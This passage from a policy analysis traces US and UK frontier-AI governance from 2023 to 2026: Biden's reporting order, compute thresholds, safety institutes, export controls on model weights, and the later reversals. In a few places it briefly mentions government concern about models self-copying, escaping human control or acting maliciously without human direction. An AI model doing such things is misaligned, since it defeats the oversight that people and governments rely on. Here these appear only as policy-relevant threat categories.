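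The owner of a covered cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if the owner didn't build models. Biden also told Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Without such a rule, a foreign developer could have avoided the chip controls by renting the chips.

The order required companies to report the results of red-teaming but did not expressly require them to do any. A developer that found its model could help design a pathogen had to tell the government this and what it had done about it, and could then legally release the model.

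### The Defense Production Act

The legal basis for these duties was the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, describes it as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. One of these powers is to demand information, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. BIS had long used the act to survey industries such as shipbuilding and electronics.

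BIS had to justify applying the Defense Production Act to AI models, and did so in the Federal Register (2024). BIS argued that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to remain competitive. The government therefore had to know which companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It also had to prepare the defence industry for enemies and terrorists who might use the models, which is why it asked about biological weapons and self-copying.

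The first part of this argument fits the act easily. The last part fits less well, although the act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. Critics could fairly object that Congress did not have AI in mind when it passed a law about wartime production. But asking questions is a modest use of the power, and the section that BIS relied on would not have let it license models or block a release. The same section makes companies' answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The public therefore learned almost nothing from the reports, and nobody outside government can judge how useful they were.

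### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. The survey covered only one moment, but the order called for continuing reports, so BIS proposed a permanent rule on 11 September 2024.

Each quarter, a company would have to email BIS if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations, planned one within six months, or was acquiring a cluster above the reporting threshold for clusters. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop. The law firm Hinckley Allen warned clients in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* that breaches could lead to civil and criminal penalties.

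The reporting burden was light. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large and wealthy, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. A more serious concern was that a government file describing where the most valuable models were stored and how their owners protected them would attract spies. BIS admitted that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

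Comments closed on 11 October, and the Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. President Trump revoked the underlying order on his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Commerce's power to survey industry came from the Defense Production Act and an earlier delegation, so the department kept that power after the revocation but was no longer instructed to use it on AI developers.

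### What 10^26 operations means

A common rule of thumb gives the compute needed to train a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model reads. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, which BIS proposed to count as two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

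Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times as much training compute as the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but only 38% of the American one. To reach the American threshold, Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens. Meta therefore had no reporting duty under the model threshold, even though Llama was one of the largest models of 2024 and anyone could download its weights. The threshold was deliberately set above existing models. Schuett and colleagues noted that the order's duties covered systems more advanced than any then in existence, and BIS wrote in September 2024 that the threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". A developer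 that started from Llama's total and increased its compute fourfold a year, the estimated growth rate for the most capable models, would have crossed the threshold about eight months later.

A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the last column below assumes that they achieve 40% of it.

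| Training run | Operations | Time at full speed | Time at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US threshold for biological models | 10^23 | 17 minutes | 42 minutes |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 28 hours | 2.9 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.4 days | 11 days |
| US threshold for general models | 10^26 | 11.6 days | 29 days |

A cluster would need about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard for AI training in 2024, to reach 10^20 operations per second at the number precision developers commonly used. The cluster threshold therefore covered facilities that could train a reportable model in about a month. A developer with half as many chips could train the same model in about two months and would still have to report it.

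### Is compute a good trigger?

Regulators chose compute largely because they could measure it before a model existed, as Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Most of a model's training has traditionally been pretraining, in which it learns from a vast amount of text. Researchers had found "scaling laws", by which a model's errors fall at a fairly predictable rate as developers add compute and data. Officials who knew the size of a planned training run could therefore roughly forecast the model's capabilities. Large runs also need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them hard to hide and limits them to a few rich companies.

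A capability test would more closely measure what the law is meant to address. But a developer can't run one until the model exists, and in 2023 nobody had agreed on which tests to use or what score should count as dangerous.

One objection to the compute threshold is that algorithms improve. If, for example, better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^25 two years later. It would then be well below the threshold but just as dangerous. Defenders can reply that the richest developers also use the better methods and will usually reach a new capability first, with the largest training runs. That is a good reply if the aim is early warning, but it does not address smaller developers who reach the same capability later. Lowering the threshold to cover them would also bring in many companies whose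 models pose little risk.

The second objection became prominent around the time BIS proposed its rule. On 12 September 2024, the day after the proposal appeared, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Such a model can improve its answers by using more compute when it responds, which a training threshold does not count. Caputo argues that this could undermine the whole approach. Leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs, perhaps because good training data was running short, while reasoning models kept improving. If capability no longer depended mainly on pretraining, training compute would predict it less well and more companies might reach the frontier.

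Caputo acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether pretraining had stalled. But the objection does not depend on a stall, because compute becomes a worse guide to capability whenever methods other than pretraining add a lot.

The BIS proposal already partly addressed this problem. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and expressly included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its answers. The compute used to teach a model to reason would therefore count, but the compute it used while reasoning for a customer would not. The duty to report clusters also helps, because a company can use the same chips to train and run a model. Caputo recommends that governments require more transparency and also monitor other inputs, including data, the compute used to run models, and new algorithms.

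Biden's order also required Commerce to revise the thresholds regularly so they would not become outdated. The September 2024 proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for general models and mainly changed the minimum link speed for a reportable cluster.

How much these faults matter depends on what companies must do when a model crosses the threshold. Biden's order required only reports, so the faults did little harm. Reporting a harmless model took some staff time, and missing a dangerous one left the government no worse informed than before. A crude measure is acceptable for that purpose. It would be much harder to defend as a test of which models a company may release, since it would delay some safe models and let some dangerous ones through. State legislators later adopted the same figure in laws that require more than reports.

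### The AI Safety Institute and the security memorandum

Within days of the order, the administration announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, around the time Britain founded its own. The institute was to develop tests for advanced models and evaluate their risks. Like its British counterpart, it had no power to demand access to a model. Caputo notes that it worked mostly through partnerships with frontier companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving it access to major new models before and after their release.

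The US government therefore had two ways to learn about a frontier model. BIS could compel a company to report the results of its own tests but did not test models itself, while the institute could test a model only if the company agreed.

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum that made the institute the main point of contact between developers and the federal government for voluntary testing. The institute had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act maliciously without human direction or to automate the development of other models. The National Security Agency would carry out classified tests on cyber threats, and the Department of Energy, which looks after American nuclear weapons, would do the same for nuclear and radiological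 threats.

The memorandum did not bind companies, so testing remained voluntary. It mostly added government expertise to that testing. A developer can test whether its model knows biology, but it cannot lawfully see the classified information needed to judge whether an answer about nuclear weapons is correct and dangerous. Much of the memorandum also encouraged the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and told them to help protect American developers from foreign spies. The administration sought to limit what frontier models could do for its enemies while using them more itself.

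### Export controls on model weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the administration extended export controls from chips to models through a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a new control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. Coverage again depended on training compute, starting at 10^26 operations, a threshold that AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* describes as adjustable.

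The controls on weights support the controls on chips. Training a frontier model takes a vast cluster, but running the finished model takes far less hardware, so a country that cannot buy enough chips to train a model could gain most of the benefit by acquiring its weights. Under the rule, a developer needed a licence to send covered weights abroad. The law-firm note *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes an exception for sending them to companies headquartered in allied and partner countries.

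Models with published weights were exempt, because an export licence cannot restrict something that anyone can already download. The rule could slow sales and deter careless transfers, but a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to a single customer in a country outside the exception could post equally powerful weights on the internet without one.

The rest of the rule extended the chip controls to most of the world. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*, a law firm's review, describes three tiers of countries. Close allies were exempt from licensing, a large middle group could expect approval, and China and other adversaries could expect refusal. BIS also capped the total computing power that the middle group could import, though data centres that met strict security requirements could obtain separate allowances. The caps were meant partly to stop Chinese companies from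 using chips in other countries' data centres.

Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the new administration's Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and announced that it would not enforce it and planned to rescind it. The GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), an opinion from Congress's audit office, found that the department had not taken the steps needed to rescind it. The controls on weights therefore remained legally in effect in May 2026, although the government had never enforced them.

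## Why did both governments turn to frontier models in 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March, which probably explains why both governments turned to frontier models in the same year. The releases do not explain what the governments chose to do, or the American chip controls, which preceded both releases. Commentators have offered four other explanations. Scientists and a network of funded advisers may have persuaded officials that AI could cause a catastrophe. The leading companies may have steered the debate to suit themselves. American officials feared losing their lead to China. Leaders also had political reasons, above all Rishi Sunak, who wanted a role for Britain after Brexit.

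Most of these explanations can be true at once. Outsiders can establish who met whom, who paid whom and the order of events, but rarely why a prime minister or president changed his mind.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The US restricts China's access to advanced chips |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
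| March 2023 | An open letter calls for a pause in training larger models |
| 29 March 2023 | The UK white paper calls rules for foundation models premature |
| 24 April 2023 | The UK funds its Taskforce, mainly to promote growth and adoption |
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman of OpenAI asks the US Senate for a licensing agency |
| 24 May 2023 | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
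| 30 May 2023 | Scientists and executives publish a statement on extinction |
| 7 June 2023 | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make promises at the White House |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden orders developers to report on their largest models |

The US imposed its chip controls nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. Ritchie and colleagues suggest the US was "perhaps anticipating" the release. That seems unlikely, since the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls by pointing to Chinese weapons and surveillance, and the first Trump administration had already tightened restrictions on Huawei and other Chinese technology companies between 2018 and 2020.

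Britain's timing is odder than that of the US. When ministers published their AI white paper, ChatGPT had been out for four months and had reached 100 million monthly users faster than any app before it, yet government policy was still to regulate only how people used AI. Ten weeks later, Sunak announced a summit on the dangers of AI, including frontier systems.

The change was probably quicker than that. On 24 April ministers were still presenting the Taskforce mainly as a way to spread AI through the economy, which leaves about six weeks for the change. In those weeks Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google to speak freely about the risks, G7 leaders discussed AI at Hiroshima, three company heads visited Downing Street, and the statement on extinction came out. Any of these could have mattered, but they happened too close together to tell from the dates alone which did.

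The change was also smaller than it looked. Sunak's government had shifted its focus and spending, but its position on new law had barely changed since March, and Sunak still refused to legislate that October.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Unlike most earlier AI systems, ChatGPT could attempt a wide range of tasks, and ministers and voters could try it for themselves.

The EU is a rough test of whether this was enough to make governments act, because it did not need a post-Brexit role and its draft AI Act had little to do with holding back China. In June 2023 the European Parliament added general-purpose AI to the draft. Providers of such systems, unless they were open-source, would have to give information to the businesses building on them. Negotiators later added heavier duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Act passed in March 2024. Three governments with quite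 different politics turned to the same kind of model within about a year, which suggests a common cause.

But the European debate began before ChatGPT. The EU's member states agreed a position that covered general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release and too soon for the chatbot to have prompted it. ChatGPT seems to have turned a fairly obscure part of the EU's AI bill into one of the main disputes over it. Open letters and company lobbyists reached Brussels as well as London and Washington, so comparing the EU with the US and UK cannot separate the effect of the technology from that of the people interpreting it.

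Comparison with the EU helps explain why governments responded so differently. European lawmakers could write binding rules quickly because the European Commission had already proposed a bill in 2021. British ministers had no bill and did not want one. Biden's party had lost the House of Representatives in the 2022 elections, so he used his existing powers.

Judging only by the dates, GPT-4 is more likely than ChatGPT to have prompted the British government's turn to frontier models. GPT-4 came out two weeks before the white paper, when officials had presumably written most of the text, so the government could have responded to it only afterwards.

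### Scientists and the open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. Neither government ordered one. The institute also wanted policymakers to introduce dedicated AI regulators, strict certification and rules on liability for harm. The signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Ian Hogarth, whom ministers put in charge of the Taskforce three months later. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited the letter in the House of Commons to argue that companies should have to show that their systems were safe.

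The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the one-sentence statement of 30 May, calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

This statement has the clearest documented link to policy. Eight days later, the UK government cited the experts' warning from the previous week in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), its press release announcing the summit. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" at the time, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). However, there is some evidence that the government had already decided to hold the summit and cited the warning to justify it. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), two people with knowledge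 of Sunak's meeting on 24 May recall him inviting the company heads to the summit, six days before the statement came out.

By the autumn, Hogarth, Bengio and Christiano all had official roles in the Taskforce, which gave them influence over what the government did next. But ministers made the appointments after Sunak had announced the summit, or at about the same time, so the appointments may be a result of the government's turn to frontier models rather than a cause of it.

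The experts also disagreed with one another. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the summit and described three camps there in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Some people shared Russell's fear that humans were about to build something cleverer than themselves and might go extinct as a result. Optimists, including Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, took a relatively benign view of the risks. Martin counted himself among the "securo-pragmatists", who see the risks as largely separate and manageable problems, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Sunak therefore had no scientific consensus to follow and had to decide whose advice to take.

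### What the companies wanted

The official account of the Downing Street meeting is the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement by Sunak and the three company heads. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", and the companies agreed to work closely with the Taskforce. Accounts differ on who raised the subject of risk, which is important to the claim that companies set the agenda. Ritchie and colleagues report that the executives discussed the severity of existential risk and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In TIME's account, the conversation began politely with economic opportunities before Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about risks.

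Both accounts could be true, since Sunak could have raised the subject and then taken the advice of the people in the room. But TIME also reports that he asked why the executives had signed the declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and the declaration was not yet public. He may have seen a draft while the organisers were collecting signatures, or the witnesses may have merged two conversations when they recalled them about twenty months later.

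Whoever first proposed testing, the companies had a lot of control over its terms. According to TIME, they agreed at the meeting to let the government test models before release, but left the details open. British officials then asked for the models' weights, which the companies refused to hand over because they were their most valuable property. The officials dropped the request after realising that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They also thought it more important to keep the companies friendly than to confront them.

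On 16 May, Altman proposed to the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law that a US or global agency license the most powerful AI systems, as reported in PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). This went further than the British government wanted to go. He also submitted *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) to the subcommittee. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the senators' hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, which also covered election deepfakes.

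Critics saw the licensing proposal as self-serving. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench "existing monopolies" (The New American, a conservative magazine, reprinted the remark from Politico). This is a good argument against licensing, but it is a poor explanation of why both governments turned to frontier models in 2023, because neither introduced licensing. Two years later Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). His statements are consistent with his never having wanted a licensing agency, having changed his mind, or having adapted to a new administration.

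### Did the companies capture the policy?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how this might be happening in the US, using 17 interviews with policy experts held in January and February 2024. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics, a foundation's grantmakers and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the US. None of those approached worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

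Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. One way companies could set the agenda was to publish their own rules, such as Anthropic's safety framework or the White House commitments, so that officials would start from those when writing binding ones. Several experts also worried about intellectual and social status, and one mentioned politicians who liked to be seen "with the cool tech CEO".

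Yet most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American policy, and they mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Two of them were doubtful, and one thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly applied to an industry with "billion-dollar training runs". Some experts reported that companies were pushing governments to regulate individual uses of AI instead of general-purpose systems. If so, at least part of the industry was working against the turn to frontier models. In the EU, where binding rules were close, interviewees described companies trying to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

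These numbers come from only seventeen interviews, which the researchers selected partly for convenience. People who see a list are also more likely to mention what is on it. Experts can report that companies try to set the agenda without knowing whether those efforts changed any decision. The lead author was also a fellow at RAND, a think tank that critics accuse of undue influence over Biden's order.

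Wei and colleagues also report that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the US rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. This doesn't show that industry created the government's new interest in AI, because companies would also have hired lobbyists if they were only reacting to it.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. They call capture an emergency but make clear that they did not try to measure how much of it occurs. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest requires restraint. All three are arguments for regulating less, so they may help explain why both governments relied so heavily on voluntary promises, but they do not explain why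 either became interested in frontier models.

### Funded advisers

Another theory, put forward by critics, is that AI fellows funded by a philanthropic foundation pushed officials to focus on the threat AI may pose to human survival instead of its present harms. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for Fortune, described this as covert influence by an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of the movement's members regard AI as a threat to human survival.

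The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022. It trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to get started, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

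Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said in a reply carried by The New American that Horizon was a separate organisation, and denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. He said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the salaries directly. Even if his account is accurate, a funder can influence a programme without choosing the participants, by deciding which programmes exist. But a list of placements does not show that the fellows changed policy, which would take evidence that one of them drafted or altered a particular measure.

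The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* alleges more specifically that RAND "heavily shaped" Biden's order and had taken $25 million from Open Philanthropy. If RAND staff did draft parts of the order, they influenced policy directly, but only drafts and correspondence could show whether they persuaded the White House to act or supplied wording to officials who had already decided to.

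In Britain the complaints were mostly about conflicts of interest. Christiano used to work at OpenAI, and Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reported that he was advising Open Philanthropy and living with its executive director when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The technology department did not respond when the newspaper asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), a briefing by the campaign group The Citizens, pointed out that two founders of DeepMind had invested in Entrepreneur First, the company of Matt Clifford, who led preparations for the summit.

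Some of the British officials involved later took or considered jobs in the industry. Clifford joined Anthropic. A writer at openDemocracy was disgusted by the move and thought it made a joke of Britain's plans for AI independence. Sunak sought official advice on becoming a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, according to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025). A job in 2025 is weak evidence of an official's motives in 2023, but officials who may want to work for a company have a reason not to offend it.

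The network's critics have a stronger case when they argue about resources. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that effective altruism and the related philosophy of longtermism receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. AlgorithmWatch works mainly on present harms, so it competes with both for attention. Even without dishonesty or bribery, money can make some experts much easier for a minister to find than others.

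### China and national security

Rivalry with China best explains the chip controls. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress and co-led by a former head of Google, warned that the US was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commission also discussed export controls. Its advice on domestic regulation was cautious and emphasized making existing rules flexible. US policy in 2022 was consistent with this advice, restricting China's access to chips and leaving American developers mostly alone.

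Rivalry with China explains the policies of 2023 less well. The fear that a model might help a terrorist make a pathogen, or escape human control, would exist even if China had no AI industry. Britain even invited China to Bletchley, which would be strange if rivalry were the main concern. Biden did justify the reporting duties he imposed partly by the needs of national defence, and knowing who holds the most valuable models is useful in a contest with China. But rivalry can also be a reason to avoid regulation. Experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that American companies regularly told policymakers that rules would make the country lose an "AI arms race".

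According to the Washington Examiner, both security hawks and effective altruists tend to favour chip controls. Such controls could appeal to people worried about Chinese weapons and to people worried about extinction, so the adoption of controls does not show which group had more influence.

### Sunak's search for a role

Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, after Liz Truss's 49 days in office. He inherited high inflation and weak productivity, and Britain had lost its say in European rules by leaving the EU. AI was a subject he knew through his connections in Silicon Valley, and one in which Britain mattered. In its press release, the government ranked the country third in the world, behind the US and China, and credited Brexit with letting it act "more quickly and agilely".

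Before meeting Biden in June, Sunak hoped to create a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023). He wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, credited him with attempting global leadership (*Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*). After the summit, Gill judged that Sunak could point to some successes, including the attendance of the US vice-president and the president of the European Commission (*Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*).

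Sunak's political needs cannot explain the timing, because he had the same needs in March, when his government addressed them by promising light regulation. They do help explain why he chose a summit. Unlike a law, a summit would put a British prime minister at the centre of events, cost little and impose nothing on companies he wanted to attract.

Biden's political motives are harder to trace. Martin suggested that the British summit acted as a "forcing function" on the US, since Biden's order came out two days before the summit opened. The summit may well have set the deadline, but it is less likely to have shaped the order's contents, because the White House had been collecting promises from companies since July.

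### How the causes combine

Three theories from political science describe how causes like these work together, and each predicts something slightly different.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In their account, policy on a subject usually changes little for years because a small group of officials and interests controls it and shares a way of seeing it. Then attention surges, people start to see the subject differently, new institutions take it up, and policy changes quickly. British AI policy fits this pattern quite well. Ministers had held since 2018 that existing regulators should deal with AI, and within a few months of the white paper a Taskforce reporting directly to the prime minister was working on catastrophic risk. But existing regulators kept their role, and no law followed.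 American chip policy fits badly, because successive administrations had tightened restrictions step by step since 2018.

Peter Haas argued in 1992 that uncertain leaders turn to "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what to do about it. The leaders then adopt the experts' way of describing the problem and give them official positions. Haas's theory predicts that policy will follow expert beliefs most closely where the experts have the best access. Sunak's questions to the company heads and his choice of Hogarth fit this. The measures fit it less well, because the signatories of the March letter wanted a pause and new regulators, and the government instead held a summit and set up a testing institute. Haas's idea is also hard to apply to a group that included the heads of three companies, who had a great deal of money at stake as well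 as expertise.

John Kingdon's theory, from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), fits the evidence best. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) applies it to the AI strategies of the Gulf countries. Kingdon described three streams that run largely separately: problems that people notice, solutions that specialists have worked out, and politics (elections, public mood and leaders' ambitions). Policy changes when all three come together during a "policy window", usually because someone Kingdon calls a "policy entrepreneur" has been waiting to connect a favourite solution to a new problem.

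If this theory is right, some of the solutions adopted in 2023 should be older than the problem, and some were. A House of Lords committee had proposed in 2018 that Britain host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. Nothing came of the proposal until ChatGPT made the problem visible to voters and Sunak gave it political backing. The theory also accounts for the different outcomes in London, Washington and Brussels, where the problem was much the same but the available powers and the leaders' interests differed. Its weakness is that it is so flexible that one can nearly always identify three streams and an entrepreneur after the event.

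On this view, most of the explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the process. The new models made people notice a problem, scientists and advisers described it as catastrophic, companies influenced which solutions looked reasonable, and leaders chose the ones that suited them. Rivalry with China had already led separately to one policy, and it gave Biden an additional reason to adopt another.

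The main dispute is over why company heads warned of extinction in May 2023. They may have believed the warning, or they may have wanted to make their products sound powerful and keep attention on future dangers instead of present ones, or both. Either motive could have produced the same public statements, so those statements cannot show how much each mattered, though private correspondence from that spring might.

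## What survived when new governments took office in 2024 and 2025?

In early 2026, both governments were still testing frontier models with the developers' consent, through the same two institutes under new names. But by then the US had abolished its only new legal duty on domestic frontier developers, and the UK had not passed the law Labour had promised.

### Labour's missing bill

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Ritchie and colleagues record. In the King's Speech later that month, ministers said they would seek to legislate but did not commit to a bill in that session of Parliament. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, the planned bill would have required companies to give their models to AISI for testing. That would have turned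 the voluntary Bletchley arrangement into a legal duty, as Labour had proposed in opposition.

In January 2025 Caputo expected the government to release the bill within weeks. The next month, news came that ministers had delayed it until at least the summer. One Labour source said officials had prepared a bill before Christmas, but another, described as senior, said there were still "no hard proposals". Both could be right if officials had a draft that ministers had never agreed to. Ministers had still not introduced a bill by early 2026.

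Labour ministers moved much faster on growth. In October 2024 they opened a Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up approvals of new technology. In January 2025 they replaced the head of the competition regulator, whose plans for promoting growth they thought inadequate. That month they also published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by Matt Clifford, who had led preparations for the Bletchley summit under Sunak. The government accepted almost all of its 50 recommendations, which covered investment in computing infrastructure, skills, the use of AI in public services, and continued support for AISI's evaluations.

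Prime Minister Keir Starmer introduced the plan by promising a British approach that would "test AI long before we regulate". Sunak had made nearly the same argument fifteen months earlier, and Labour called him an "inaction man" for it.

### Trump's revocations

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave three senior advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that obstructed the new policy, as far as the law allowed.

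Revoking an executive order cancels the president's instructions but leaves in place any rules agencies have already made. Caputo pointed out that many of the rules Biden had called for would remain until the agencies withdrew them. The surviving rules made little difference to frontier developers, because the Commerce Department had never finished its reporting rule.

Trump's officials objected less to the requirements in Biden's order than to the regulation that might follow. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Trump went further in a December 2025 order on state laws, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calling Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That is hard to reconcile with reporting duties that would have taken a few large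 companies very little time. The worry that reporting might lead to further regulation is more reasonable, since a government that collects such reports is better placed to regulate later.

In May 2025 the Trump administration also abandoned Biden's January 2025 export rule, though it did not formally rescind it. The US Department of Commerce has since let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Officials approved these sales individually, whereas Biden's rule would have capped both countries' imports using a general formula.

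### Two refusals in Paris

France hosted the third summit in the series on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". Dozens of countries, including China, signed its closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and the UK refused.

Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest American explanation in his speech at the summit. He said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety" (quoted in Whittlestone, *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*). He argued that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry and that countries would win the AI future by building. According to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), Vance also warned against "ideological bias" in AI and criticised European laws on data protection and online platforms, under which American companies risk large fines.

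The British government gave almost the opposite reason. A spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. The criticism was fair, but the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had written and signed, was also vague about governance. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* reports that many observers saw the refusal as a reversal, given Labour's earlier plan to regulate.

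The blogger Zvi wrote in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that the meeting was "centrally coordination against AI Safety". If he is right, a government's refusal to sign the summit's statement is poor evidence that it had lost interest in safety. Vance's speech is much better evidence, at least about the US.

### Two new names

On 14 February, three days after the summit ended, Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes him as saying that the institute's work "won't change". It lists the risks the institute would study as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office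 on criminal misuse.

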